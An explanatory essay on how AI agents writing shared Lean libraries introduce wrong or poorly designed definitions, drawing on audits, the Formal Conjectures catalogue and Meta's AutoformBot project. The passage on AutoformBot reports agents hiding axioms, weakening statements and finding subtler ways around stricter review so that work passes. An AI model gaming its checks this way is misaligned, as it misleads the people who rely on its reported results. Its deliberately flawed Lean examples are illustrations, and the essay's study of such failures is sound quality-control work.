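# Quality control for AI agents that extend shared formal and software libraries

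## Shared libraries and what a proof checker guarantees

A shared library is a collection of definitions, theorems or program code that many separate projects build on. Programmers have relied on such libraries for decades. One person writes and publishes a sorting routine, and others call it instead of writing their own. Mathematicians who write computer-checkable proofs do the same. The mathematician Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that someone whose proof needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite the library's version instead of proving it again.

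Until recently, people wrote nearly all of this material. AI agents, which are language models that work through many steps with tools, now write a great deal of it, faster than anyone can read it. Automatic checks catch only some of the possible problems. A contribution can compile and pass every test but still define the wrong thing, change what older results mean, or be so awkward to build on that later work has to redo it.

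### Definitions, statements and proofs

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, that is, a language in which people write mathematics precisely enough for a program to check it. Its main community library is called Mathlib. A Lean file consists mostly of definitions, theorem statements and proofs, and three lines are enough to show one of each:

```
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ d, d ∣ n → d = 1 ∨ d = n
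theorem isPrime_one : IsPrime 1 :=
  fun _ h => Or.inl (Nat.dvd_one.mp h)
```

The `def` line defines a natural number n as `IsPrime` when every divisor of n equals either 1 or n. The `theorem` line states that 1 has this property. The last line proves it by taking any divisor of 1 and citing a library lemma that such a divisor must be 1.

Lean accepts all three lines, even though 1 is not a prime number. The definition omits the condition that n is not 1 (Mathlib's own definition of a prime does exclude 1). Lean does not reject the definition, because a definition only names a condition and doesn't claim that anything is true. Lean does check that the condition makes sense, for instance that both sides of the divisibility sign are numbers. But it can't check that the condition matches what mathematicians mean by "prime", because that meaning appears nowhere in the file.

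The mistake also doesn't show up at once, because many familiar facts still hold. For example, every number that satisfies `IsPrime`, apart from 2, is still odd. The mistake shows up only when someone tries to prove that every number factors uniquely into primes, since 6 is now both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3.

### What the kernel checks

Lean's kernel is the small program that accepts or rejects each proof. Authors rarely write a proof out in full. They use tactics, commands that build all or part of a proof, and every tactic must produce its result in Lean's core logic. According to the Lean manual, the kernel does nothing except check those results, so a bug in a tactic does not let a false theorem through.

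The kernel guarantees only that a proof establishes its statement, given the definitions and axioms in force. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, likewise says that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one somebody intended.

Lean proofs also depend on axioms, which are statements that Lean takes as true without proof. Three are standard. One makes two propositions equal when each implies the other, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one lets users treat related objects as equal, as when fractions such as 1/2 and 2/4 become one number. Anyone can declare more axioms, and the reliability of a theorem that uses them depends on whether they are sound.

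In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof, which lets an author postpone one step and continue with the rest of the file. Lean turns each `sorry` into an axiom, so a theorem can appear proved in the editor even though a lemma it depends on has no proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other results.

The Lean Language Reference recommends a tool called comparator for checking proofs from untrusted sources, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Someone trustworthy first writes the theorem statement in a separate file, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, including all the definitions the statement depends on, and uses only permitted axioms.

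The kernel is itself a program, and it has had bugs. After several came to light in August 2026, Lean's creator announced that Lean would come with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them has been formally proved consistent, meaning that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. When someone checks a proof with all of these kernels, a bad proof can now get through only if a bug affects every one of them, so the proof side of the guarantee is strong.

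On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof separately. Several independent checkers checked the proof. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's library proved this statement. Nobody had to read the 17 million lines, but this depended on Mathlib already containing every definition that the statement needs.

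### Interfaces, pull requests and tests

Most people who use a library never look inside its definitions. They work through the interface (API), which is the set of lemmas or functions that come with a definition. For example, *The Lean Mathematical Library* (The mathlib Community, 2020) describes how Mathlib constructs the real numbers by Cauchy completion. Someone who proves a theorem in analysis can ignore this construction and use the lemmas about addition, order and limits. A good interface protects downstream code, which depends on the library, from changes to the insides of a definition. It also means that few people read the definition again once it is in the library.

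New material usually arrives as a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review. Continuous integration (CI) then builds the library with the change and runs the automatic checks. These often include linters, which flag patterns known to cause trouble in code that compiles. In Mathlib, a human reviewer also has to approve every addition. A library's maintainers are the people with the authority to accept changes.

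Ordinary software libraries work the same way, except that tests take the place of the kernel. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. This is much weaker than a proof, because a sorting function can pass on fifty lists and fail on the next, whereas a proof that its output is always sorted covers every list. Neither a test nor a proof checks whether the author wrote down the right expectation.

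*CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared Lean library, built on Mathlib, that aims among other things to let developers prove everyday code correct. One example is a theorem that merge sort needs at most n log n comparisons (rounding the logarithm up) to sort a list of length n. To count comparisons, the programmer places a marker by hand at each one, and the marker advances a counter. The paper acknowledges that a user could get these markers wrong. If the programmer leaves them out, the counter stays at zero. The theorem still holds, since zero is within the bound, but it no longer bounds the number of comparisons the program makes.

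### How checked code can still be bad

Technical debt now means the extra work created later by code that works today but makes future changes harder. In 1992 Ward Cunningham, reporting on a program for managing investment portfolios, compared shipping first-draft code to borrowing money. A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it by rewriting the code. Until then, the extra effort of working with the flawed code is the interest. In a shared library, much of that effort falls on people who didn't write the code.

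Not every flaw in a library is a debt of this kind, and it is useful to keep three failures apart.

A misdefinition is a definition that compiles but does not capture the notion that its name and documentation describe. `IsPrime` is one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives another in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. He names a proposition after Fermat's Last Theorem and defines it to say that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The definition looks right and compiles, but the proposition is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error is relatively benign because anyone who tries to prove the proposition will get stuck. `IsPrime` is more dangerous because people can prove many theorems about it.

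Design debt is technical debt in the choice of definitions, their generality and their interfaces. The definitions are faithful, meaning they have the same mathematical content as the informal notions, and the theorems are true. For example, Mathlib used to have single definitions that combined an algebraic structure with an ordering. Each pairing of a type of algebra with a type of order needed its own definition, so the number of definitions multiplied and Lean's automatic search had more of them to go through. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports that the balance between convenience and speed had shifted with the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, and the community split the combined definitions into separate parts for algebra and order. The original design contained no mathematical error and was a reasonable choice until the library outgrew it.

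Drift is a gradual change in what a library's names and results mean as people or agents edit, duplicate or replace definitions. Suppose a contributor repairs `IsPrime` by adding the missing condition. The theorem that 1 is prime stops compiling. Other theorems that mention `IsPrime` may still compile unedited, although they now cover one number fewer. This change is an improvement, but the compiler would not distinguish it from a harmful one.

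Drift can also happen by accident. Lean authors often open a "section", a block in which they declare assumptions once for many theorems. Baanen and colleagues warn that when someone moves code between files and loses the line that closes the section, the assumptions still apply where nobody intended them to and can change the meaning of later statements. Mathlib has a linter for this mistake.

All three failures involve definitions, where an error does more harm than in a proof. The kernel normally rejects a faulty proof. A theorem's users depend only on its statement, and someone can later fill a gap left as a `sorry` without disturbing anything else, because Lean treats all proofs of the same proposition as equal. The mathlib Community lists this among the basic features of Lean's logic.

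Definitions, by contrast, appear in the statements of theorems, so a flawed definition affects every theorem that mentions it and every definition built on it. If someone used `IsPrime` to define a semiprime as a product of two primes, then 1 and 5 would both be semiprimes, since 1 = 1 × 1 and 5 = 1 × 5. Any project that imported this definition of semiprimes would also import the error, even if it never mentioned primes. The more that depends on a definition, the more work it takes to repair. Some theorems turn out to be false, others need new proofs, and someone has to check whether those that still compile mean what their users think.

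### The size of libraries in 2026

Mathlib began in 2017 and had about 140,000 lines of code at the end of 2019. By October 2026, according to Hales, it had grown to 2.5 million lines, with nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and more than 700 contributors.

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof runs to 13 million lines, which Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* puts at over five times the size of Mathlib. That count somewhat overstates the scale of the work, because about 2.5 million of the lines are generated boilerplate, according to a companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. The same document says the code is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. Buzzard compiled the proof himself on a 96-core machine and reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it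 took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib.

The quality of this intermediate code hardly matters for the theorem. None of the many definitions the agents introduced appears in the final statement, which a comparator matched to Mathlib's own, so a badly chosen definition could have wasted effort but not changed what the agents proved.

A library meant for others to import has no such protection. On November 4, 2026, the company Axiom released a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of roughly 7,500 pages. Coordinated swarms of AI agents wrote the Lean version, which has about 16 million lines according to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. Axiom invites researchers and other agents to use the library's definitions and theorems directly in new proofs, so the definitions are a large part of the product.

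Individuals now work at a similar scale. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes a colleague who had never used Lean before March 2026 and has since produced several million lines.

Human checking has not kept up. In October 2026 Axiom also announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem is stated in Tau Ceti, an AI-written and AI-reviewed library built on Mathlib. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines. Around 5,600 of these contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list. Buzzard wrote on Xena in November that he had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

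## Wrong definitions that the checker accepts

Few people know the sporadic groups well enough to check their definitions. But authors also define familiar concepts incorrectly, and the error can remain undetected after the definition compiles, a first set of lemmas is proved and a reviewer reads it.

### How a misdefinition gets in and stays

A function f on the real numbers is bounded when one number M satisfies |f(x)| ≤ M for every x. Suppose an AI agent adds this notion to a library as follows:

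```
def BoundedFun (f : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop := ∀ x, ∃ M : ℝ, |f x| ≤ M
theorem boundedFun_sin : BoundedFun Real.sin :=
  fun x => ⟨1, Real.abs_sin_le_one x⟩
theorem boundedFun_all (f : ℝ → ℝ) : BoundedFun f :=
  fun x => ⟨|f x|, le_rfl⟩
```

The first line means "for every x there is an M with |f(x)| at most M". The agent has swapped the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", so M can depend on x. Choosing M = |f(x)| always works, so every function counts as bounded, even f(x) = x, as the last theorem proves.

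The definition is well formed, so it compiles. The agent then checks it by proving a few lemmas, such as that the sine function is bounded. That proof gives the bound 1 and cites the library's proof that |sin x| ≤ 1. A proof under the correct definition would use the same bound and the same fact, arranged slightly differently. A reviewer therefore sees a familiar name, the right symbols and sensible lemmas. After the merge, few users will read the definition. The theorem `boundedFun_all` would expose the mistake, but nobody states it unless they already suspect the definition.

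The effect on later theorems depends on where "bounded" appears in them. Theorems that conclude that something is bounded become trivial to prove. For example, proving that every continuous periodic function is bounded normally takes some work, but with `BoundedFun` the proof is one line and uses neither continuity nor periodicity.

A wrong definition of boundedness can make theorems that rely on it false, and so unprovable. If f is bounded, f(x)/x should tend to 0 as x grows, but the wrong definition counts f(x) = x as bounded, for which the ratio stays at 1. An agent that can't prove the theorem may trace the problem back to the definition. Or it may add the assumption that some M satisfies |f(x)| ≤ M for all x. The theorem then compiles, but the library contains two notions of boundedness, and the correct one appears only as a hypothesis.

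Still other theorems look normal, and a library that contains only theorems like these gives no sign that anything is wrong. A bounded continuous function has an integral over the interval from 0 to 1 under either definition, because continuity is enough. If f is bounded, then so is −f, and the natural proof uses the hypothesis as a reader would expect.

Buzzard's misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem has the opposite flaw. It is too strong, because it allows zeros, which makes it false. It does harm only when someone uses it as an assumption. A theorem of the form "if this statement holds, then X" would be provable for any X, because everything follows from a false assumption. Such a theorem is vacuous, meaning that it holds only because its conditions can never be met.

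Trying to prove a statement is a much better way to find out that it is too strong than that it is too weak, because a weak statement is easier to prove than the correct version. An agent that gets credit for compiled proofs has no incentive to look for this weakness.

### Lean's default values

Many wrong statements come from conventions that differ from ordinary mathematical usage. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of its type, so Mathlib assigns values to expressions that a textbook would call undefined. Division by zero gives 0, and so does the real square root of a negative number. Subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0.

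These conventions are consistent, and they save authors from proving that a denominator is nonzero each time they write a fraction. But they change what some formulas mean. For natural numbers, (n − 1) + 1 = n fails at n = 0. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives another example. An AI that formalizes "3/2 = 1.5" without a type annotation can end up with 3/2 = 1, which Lean will prove because it treats the numbers as natural numbers and rounds the quotient down.

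A definition can inherit such a default without showing it. If an author defines the average of a list as its sum divided by its length, the empty list has average 0. Anyone who then tries to prove that a list of numbers between 1 and 5 has an average between 1 and 5 will fail until they exclude the empty list.

### Six kinds of misformalization

The best catalogue of such errors is in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper describing a repository begun at Google DeepMind that holds 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open problems. The paper classifies 291 misformalizations that contributors have found and fixed. A misformalization is a formal statement that does not capture the intended one, because of an error in either a definition or the statement itself. The paper separates errors in translating a precise source from errors that arise because the source is incomplete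 or wrong.

| Where the error arises | Type | Fixed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic: the author misjudges how Lean parses an expression | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic: the author misjudges how Lean represents an object or operation | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation: wrong quantifier, wrong connective or missing hypothesis | 140 (48%) |
| Unsaid in the source | Implicit convention: the source relies on experts to supply a condition | 23 (8%) |
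| Source | Reporting: the statement changed as people repeated it | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical: the source has a genuine error | 1 (under 1%) |

The syntactic example is a misplaced bracket. One of Paul Erdős's problems is to determine whether a certain ratio f(n)/n has an infinite upper limit. The bracket moved "= ∞" inside the limit, so the formal problem became whether the ratio itself is infinite for infinitely many n, which is impossible for a ratio of two whole numbers.

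Semantic errors often involve zero. One contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring the i-th coefficient to be odd for every natural number i. In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every i, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so every theorem about such polynomials would have been vacuous.

Another definition was meant to describe groups of polynomial growth. In these groups, the number of elements reachable in n steps from a finite set of generators is at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d. The author required this for all n, including 0. One element, the identity, is reachable in 0 steps, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0. With d = 0 the bound is a constant, so the definition admitted only finite groups and excluded the integers, a standard example of polynomial growth. Finite groups do have polynomial growth, so testing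 the definition only on them would not have revealed the error. The fix was to require the bound only for n > 0.

Misrepresentation, the largest category, includes the mistake in `BoundedFun`. Another Erdős problem is whether, for all k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a graph that needs k colors and has a further property involving r. The Lean file declared the set of vertices at the top of a section, which fixed the vertices before the graph was chosen. The formal question was therefore whether every set of vertices supports such a graph. A single vertex doesn't, because it needs only one color.

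The next example, from Ben Green's list of open problems, concerns two sets that each contain at least N^0.49 of the whole numbers from 1 to N. The question is whether some sum of one element from each set must be composite. Experts understand that N should be large, but the Lean version covered every N ≥ 1. When N = 1, both sets can be {1}, so the only sum is 2, which is prime, and the answer is trivially no.

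Errors in the sources are rarer. In 1968 Erdős and András Hajnal asked about infinite graphs whose smaller subgraphs have chromatic number *at most* countable infinity. A 1969 paper by Erdős left out "at most", which allowed trivial solutions. In the single case of a mathematical error, the source had omitted an upper bound, which made the problem trivial.

Translation accounts for 252 of the 291 cases, so most of the errors arose even though the source was clear. The counts cover only errors that somebody found, and we can't tell from them how many remain.

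### How common the errors are

*Formal Conjectures* also reports an audit that comes closer to measuring an error rate. The auditors randomly sampled 100 statements from those in the repository that were not open problems. They combined later repairs with manual and AI-assisted checks and found 14 unfaithful statements. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original. Four were unprovable as written. The other three were weaker than intended, so a prover could receive credit for an easier result.

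The paper treats 14% as a lower bound. The sample included 43 simple lemmas meant to test or support definitions, so the rate among research-level statements may well be higher. The repository also requires people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics to review every contribution. If the statements were library entries, someone would probably discover the errors in the four unprovable ones when trying to prove them, but the three weak ones would become theorems.

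Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, used programs to audit more material. They checked five widely used collections of Lean problems for testing AI provers, along with copies and adaptations of them, totaling 13 versions and about 10,000 problems. Their checkers look for risky patterns. For example, when a checker finds a division, it tries to prove that the divisor is not zero and reports the line if it can't.

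The checkers produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of these, the program could certify a defect, such as a counterexample to the theorem, a contradiction among its hypotheses or an unsound axiom. Neither figure is an error rate, because the same problem can appear in several versions, and a warning can be a false alarm when the source excludes zero in a way the checker doesn't recognize. A program of this kind also misses many errors of meaning, such as the one in `BoundedFun`, which contains no division, subtraction or contradiction.

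The manual part of the audit found errors that no pattern search would find. A problem in the ProverBench collection gives the integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy through the formula x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u stands for y − 2x. The source formula has x and u swapped. The Lean version also omits the condition u = y − 2x and asserts the formula for every n, when each solution should satisfy it for some n.

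A statement in CombiBench had the opposite defect and was too easy to prove. It described a number N as the smallest period of a sequence by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But Lean could trivially prove that 0 was a period, because shifting a sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, and a prover could derive any conclusion from them.

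Even auditors can misjudge a missing hypothesis. ProofNet includes a linear algebra exercise about a linear map T on a space V. The task is to prove that V has a subspace that T maps onto the whole range of T and that meets the null space of T only in 0. The Lean version omits the condition that V is finite-dimensional, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues call essential. But the result holds in every dimension given the axiom of choice, which is available in Lean. The formal statement is therefore true and more general than the textbook's, which would be an improvement in a library.

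### Meta's textbook library

Errors in a library spread, whereas errors in benchmarks mostly stand alone. The most prominent case so far is Meta's AutoformBot, a system in which thousands of AI agents translate textbooks into Lean, presented in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, May 2026). The system was applied to 26 open-access books with little or no human involvement, and it produced a library of over 45,000 declarations and about 500,000 lines. By the paper's count, the agents successfully formalized 2,855 of the 4,007 definitions and theorems they aimed at, or 71%.

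What counted as "successfully" depended mainly on AI judges. The code first had to compile. For each statement in a book, one agent then found the matching Lean declaration, and three AI judges each scored it from 0 to 5, one for faithfulness to the book, one for the integrity of the proof and one for code quality. A statement passed if every judge gave it at least 3. The instructions included rules to prevent generous grading. For example, the faithfulness score could not exceed 2 if the judge's own reasoning described a discrepancy as "significant" or "notable".

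Rammal and colleagues also reported that agents hid axioms deep in the code and weakened statements. Some agents oversimplified the definition of a difficult foundational object, such as a manifold, and the error could then affect many statements that depended on it. Stricter reviewing helped, but the agents found subtler ways around it. The paper reports that human experts who inspected one book broadly agreed with the automated judges.

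Lean users who looked at other parts of the library disagreed. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes their comments from the Lean community's online forum. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta had reported 56% (only *Geometry of Manifolds* has that figure). He could not find one statement without a fatal error and concluded that "0% of the statements here are accurately formalized". Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry book, for which Meta had reported 60%. As far as he could see, the agents had succeeded on everything in it that Mathlib already contained and failed on the rest. Christian Merten disputed that the project had produced anything useful in this respect.

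These comments cover two of the 26 books, both in areas where Mathlib has large gaps or the objects are hard to define. They don't show that the real analysis book, with a reported 99%, is equally bad, but they undermine the 71% figure because the same judges scored every book. A single bad definition could also explain why the same book has figures of 56% and 0%. If the library defines "manifold" incorrectly, a theorem about manifolds can have the right hypotheses, the right conclusion and a valid proof, and still be about something else. A judge who checks the book one statement at a time may then pass dozens of theorems that share that error.

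Meta (2026) did not answer these criticisms directly in its June 2026 slides, but it listed work with Lean experts on faithfulness checking, cheating prevention and quality control as a next step.

### Lean code that proves something else

Lean code can also fail to match its paper when every definition is right. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard reported on Xena that, of 290 results with code, around 38 had code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some of the formalizations were incomplete.

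So for about 13% of these results, a reader who relied only on the words "checked in Lean" would have been wrong about what Lean had checked. This does not confirm the other 87%. Buzzard noted that nobody had yet systematically compared the formal statements with the papers, though he had no reason to expect failures.

OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time has a narrower gap. Its formal main statement came from the Formal Conjectures repository, with changes only to details like imports and notation. Bastounis and colleagues compared the steps of the written proof with the Lean version. One lemma in the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a solution by the first m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5. Another estimate has a different bound in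 Lean, proved by a different argument.

Because of these differences, the Lean code doesn't confirm the paper's lemmas. This matters to anyone who wants to cite a lemma or who imports the Lean version believing it is the same result. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and the differences don't affect the truth of the main theorem.

Comparing a formal statement with a paper can take a lot of reading. According to Buzzard, one proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. Yanahama and Sannai wrote a program that finds the declarations a reader needs to check. It collects every definition used in a theorem's statement, then everything those definitions use, and so on. It skips anything that appears only in proofs, because the kernel has checked the proofs.

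The method reduced 227 declarations to 14 for one theorem about Brownian motion, and 1,963 to 5 for Carleson's theorem on Fourier series. In a cryptography project that consists mostly of definitions, the average reduction was only 27%. A library written for others to import is likely to resemble the cryptography project, because much of what it offers is definitions. The method also assumes that Mathlib's own definitions are correct.

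Sometimes a proof is evidence that the formal statement is right. Buzzard argues that the best reason to trust Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the true group would normally be missing from the list, and the theorem that the list is complete would be false. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition that admits too many groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove, as happens with theorems about `BoundedFun`.

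### Whether a program could guarantee faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system can solve this problem in general. Their argument starts with a textbook author who picks p from a list of polynomials with integer coefficients. The author defines n* as the least natural number n for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

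The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n* does. If the equation has a solution for every n, there is no least n without one, so the remark refers to nothing. Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator must then refuse to translate it. To do so reliably, the translator has to determine whether n* exists.

A theorem completed by Yuri Matiyasevich in 1970 shows that polynomial equations can encode the behavior of computer programs. For any program, one can write a polynomial equation with at most nine unknowns that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. The number n* then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.

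No algorithm can decide this for all programs, even with access to an oracle for the halting problem, a hypothetical device that always determines whether a given program halts on a given input. Bastounis and colleagues construct even harder versions, with no upper limit on the difficulty, by alternating more quantifiers in the definition of n*.

They also show how an AI would get past Lean without solving the problem. Mathlib has a function that returns the least element of a set of natural numbers, and it returns 0 for the empty set. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, the equation always has a solution (x₁ = n, x₂ = 0), so n* does not exist. Lean still assigns it the value 0, which makes r = 1, and proves the identity. A system that revises its translation until Lean accepts it would stop at this mistranslation.

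The mathematics is sound, but its practical implications are more limited than the paper's claim that faithful translation is "harder than any computational problem" suggests. The result applies only to a translator that must give a correct verdict on every possible text, not to one that may answer "I don't know". The result also doesn't favor people over machines, since nobody has a method for settling all such questions. Programming has a similar limit, in that no program can find every bug in every other program, but bug-finding tools are still useful.

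The result also depends on a strict idea of faithfulness. One could write in Lean that *if* n is the least number with the required property, then the identity holds for 1/(n + 1). This makes the textbook's assumption explicit without requiring anyone to decide whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues would still count it as a mistranslation when n does not exist, but many mathematicians would accept it.

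Undecidability also doesn't explain much of what has gone wrong. A knowledgeable reader can recognize a swapped quantifier, a forgotten zero or an oversimplified manifold. Bastounis and colleagues attribute the failure of Meta's library to the cycle of guessing and checking, but Rammal and colleagues' own account suggests the more ordinary explanation that agents took shortcuts and the AI judges missed some of them.

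When a definition refers to "the least", "the limit" or "the unique" object, Lean may silently supply a default if no such object exists. As a precaution, a library can require each such definition to come with a proof that the object exists, or an explicit assumption that it does. Textbooks usually give that proof, so the translator only has to formalize it.

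## Correct definitions that are hard to build on

Most mathematical ideas have more than one correct definition, and contributors to a library have to choose one. A group, for example, is a set with an associative operation, an identity element and an inverse for every element. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, points out that the definition only needs to require a left inverse, because one can prove that it is also a right inverse. Lean defines groups this way, so anyone showing that something is a group has less to prove. The library already contains the proof that the left inverse is also a right inverse.

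The kernel accepts either version, and the same theorems hold under both, but the choice affects how much work it takes to write the next theorem. The amount of work depends on how general the definition is, how well it fits with what the library already contains, and whether the interface lets the writer avoid unfolding the definition (replacing its name with its full content).

### The cost of transport

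Suppose an agent needs even numbers and writes its own definition instead of using Mathlib's, which is called `Even`:

```
def EvenNat (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k
theorem evenNat_iff (n : ℕ) : EvenNat n ↔ Even n :=
  ⟨fun ⟨k, h⟩ => ⟨k, by omega⟩, fun ⟨k, h⟩ => ⟨k, by omega⟩⟩
theorem evenNat_add {m n : ℕ} (hm : EvenNat m) (hn : EvenNat n) :
    EvenNat (m + n) :=
  (evenNat_iff _).mpr (((evenNat_iff m).mp hm).add ((evenNat_iff n).mp hn))
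```

`EvenNat` is faithful. Mathlib's `Even` requires n = r + r for some r, and the first theorem proves that the two definitions agree on natural numbers. But Mathlib's theorems are stated for `Even`, so someone has to transport each one, or carry it over, before it applies to `EvenNat`. The last theorem does this for the fact that the sum of two even numbers is even. It converts both hypotheses to `Even`, applies Mathlib's result and converts the conclusion back.

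Here transport takes a line or two per theorem. It takes much more work when the two versions are large structures and proving that they agree is hard.

`EvenNat` is also less general than Mathlib's `Even`, which works for any type with addition, including integers and polynomials. A theorem proved for `Even` in general applies to all of these types, but someone would have to prove the polynomial version of a theorem about `EvenNat` separately.

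Sometimes the choice between definitions that mathematicians regard as interchangeable depends on what the library already contains. Maryna Viazovska's solution of the sphere-packing problem in eight dimensions uses integrals along paths in the complex plane. The exact path doesn't matter in a written proof, but Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* that they had to pick one in Lean. They chose paths made of horizontal and vertical segments because Mathlib already had the theorem that allows one path to replace another, but only for rectangles.

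The interface matters because Lean's automation rarely unfolds definitions. According to Baanen and colleagues, most tactics unfold a definition only if its author has marked it as safe to unfold. If a new definition comes without lemmas, its users have to unfold it by hand in each proof, and a later change to the definition can break all those proofs.

When the design is good, later improvements can take little work. Lee gives the example of a project led by the mathematician Terence Tao, which formalized a theorem containing the bound 2K¹². Another mathematician then lowered the exponent from 12 to 11 by changing a constant in the proof from 1/9 to 1/8. Updating the Lean version seems to have been quite easy, because the compiler shows which steps a changed constant breaks.

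### An agent's 62 definitions

In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, Ilin and Nugent (2026) studied how an agent makes these choices. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a Lean statement of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem and the proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*, and told it to follow that proof.

The theorem is about sheaves. A sheaf of abelian groups on a space assigns a group with commutative addition to each open set, such as the continuous real-valued functions on that set. Elements can be restricted to smaller open sets, and elements that agree on overlaps glue into a single element. The cohomology of a sheaf is a sequence of groups, numbered from 0, that measure how far local pieces fail to fit together globally. Grothendieck's theorem states that, on a space satisfying a finiteness condition, every cohomology group numbered above the dimension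 of the space is zero. The dimension here is the Krull dimension, the number of steps in the longest chain of nested irreducible closed sets. A surface has dimension 2 because it contains curves, which contain points.

Ilin and Nugent wrote the theorem's statement by hand using only definitions already in Mathlib, so the agent couldn't make the theorem trivial by defining one of its terms conveniently. But the proof needed many notions that Mathlib lacked, and the agent had to define those.

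It produced a complete proof in nine active days, from March 27 to April 4, 2026. One of the two authors, an expert in Lean and Mathlib, then spent a week reviewing the roughly 5,000 lines as library code. The authors turned the review into a checklist, which Claude and OpenAI's Codex worked through for about two weeks. This work included shortening the code and bringing it closer to Mathlib's style. The same expert then reviewed the result.

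The first review found that the proof had exactly the expected structure, and Ilin and Nugent say that no agent could have done this a year earlier. The definitions were the weakest part. The agent wrote 62 of its own, and the reviewer judged that only one was done the right way.

That definition describes how a closed subset sits inside a space. Mathlib already had the same construction for open subsets, and the agent probably copied the lemmas from there. The notion is natural, its name is accurate, and later proofs could use its lemmas without unfolding the definition. Ilin and Nugent consider the other 61 definitions poorly done and not very useful for future formalizations.

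The main example is the finitely generated subsheaf. Given finitely many elements of a sheaf, each defined on some open set, the subsheaf they generate is the smallest part of the sheaf that contains them all and is itself a sheaf. Hartshorne's proof uses these subsheaves because together they make up the whole sheaf, and on the spaces in question it is enough to prove the theorem for each of them.

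The agent defined finitely generated subsheaves only for sheaves of abelian groups on a topological space, which was all the proof required. But the same idea works for sheaves of rings, if one also allows multiplication when generating the subsheaves. It also works on a site, a more abstract setting that replaces open sets with any objects that have a suitable notion of covering.

If a later author needs finitely generated subsheaves on a site, the agent's lemmas don't apply, so the author has to write a new definition and prove the lemmas again. The library then has two versions of the definition for topological spaces, because the open sets of a topological space form a site. Anyone who wants to use old and new results together must prove that the two versions agree on topological spaces and then transport each theorem. Ilin and Nugent argue that this can be harder than redoing everything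 from scratch, which calls into question the value of the original formalization. They write that a human library designer would define the general construction first and then add convenient special cases.

Other definitions served no purpose beyond the proof at hand. One gave a name to the condition that n is less than the dimension of X. The name hides the inequality from `simp`, Lean's simplification tactic, which depends on the form of an expression. Another had a long name mentioning cohomology and filtered colimits, although it has nothing to do with either and is equivalent to a definition already in Mathlib. If someone proves useful properties of the duplicate, Lean may not treat them as the properties Mathlib has for the original. Replacing one name with the other can then break a proof in confusing ways.

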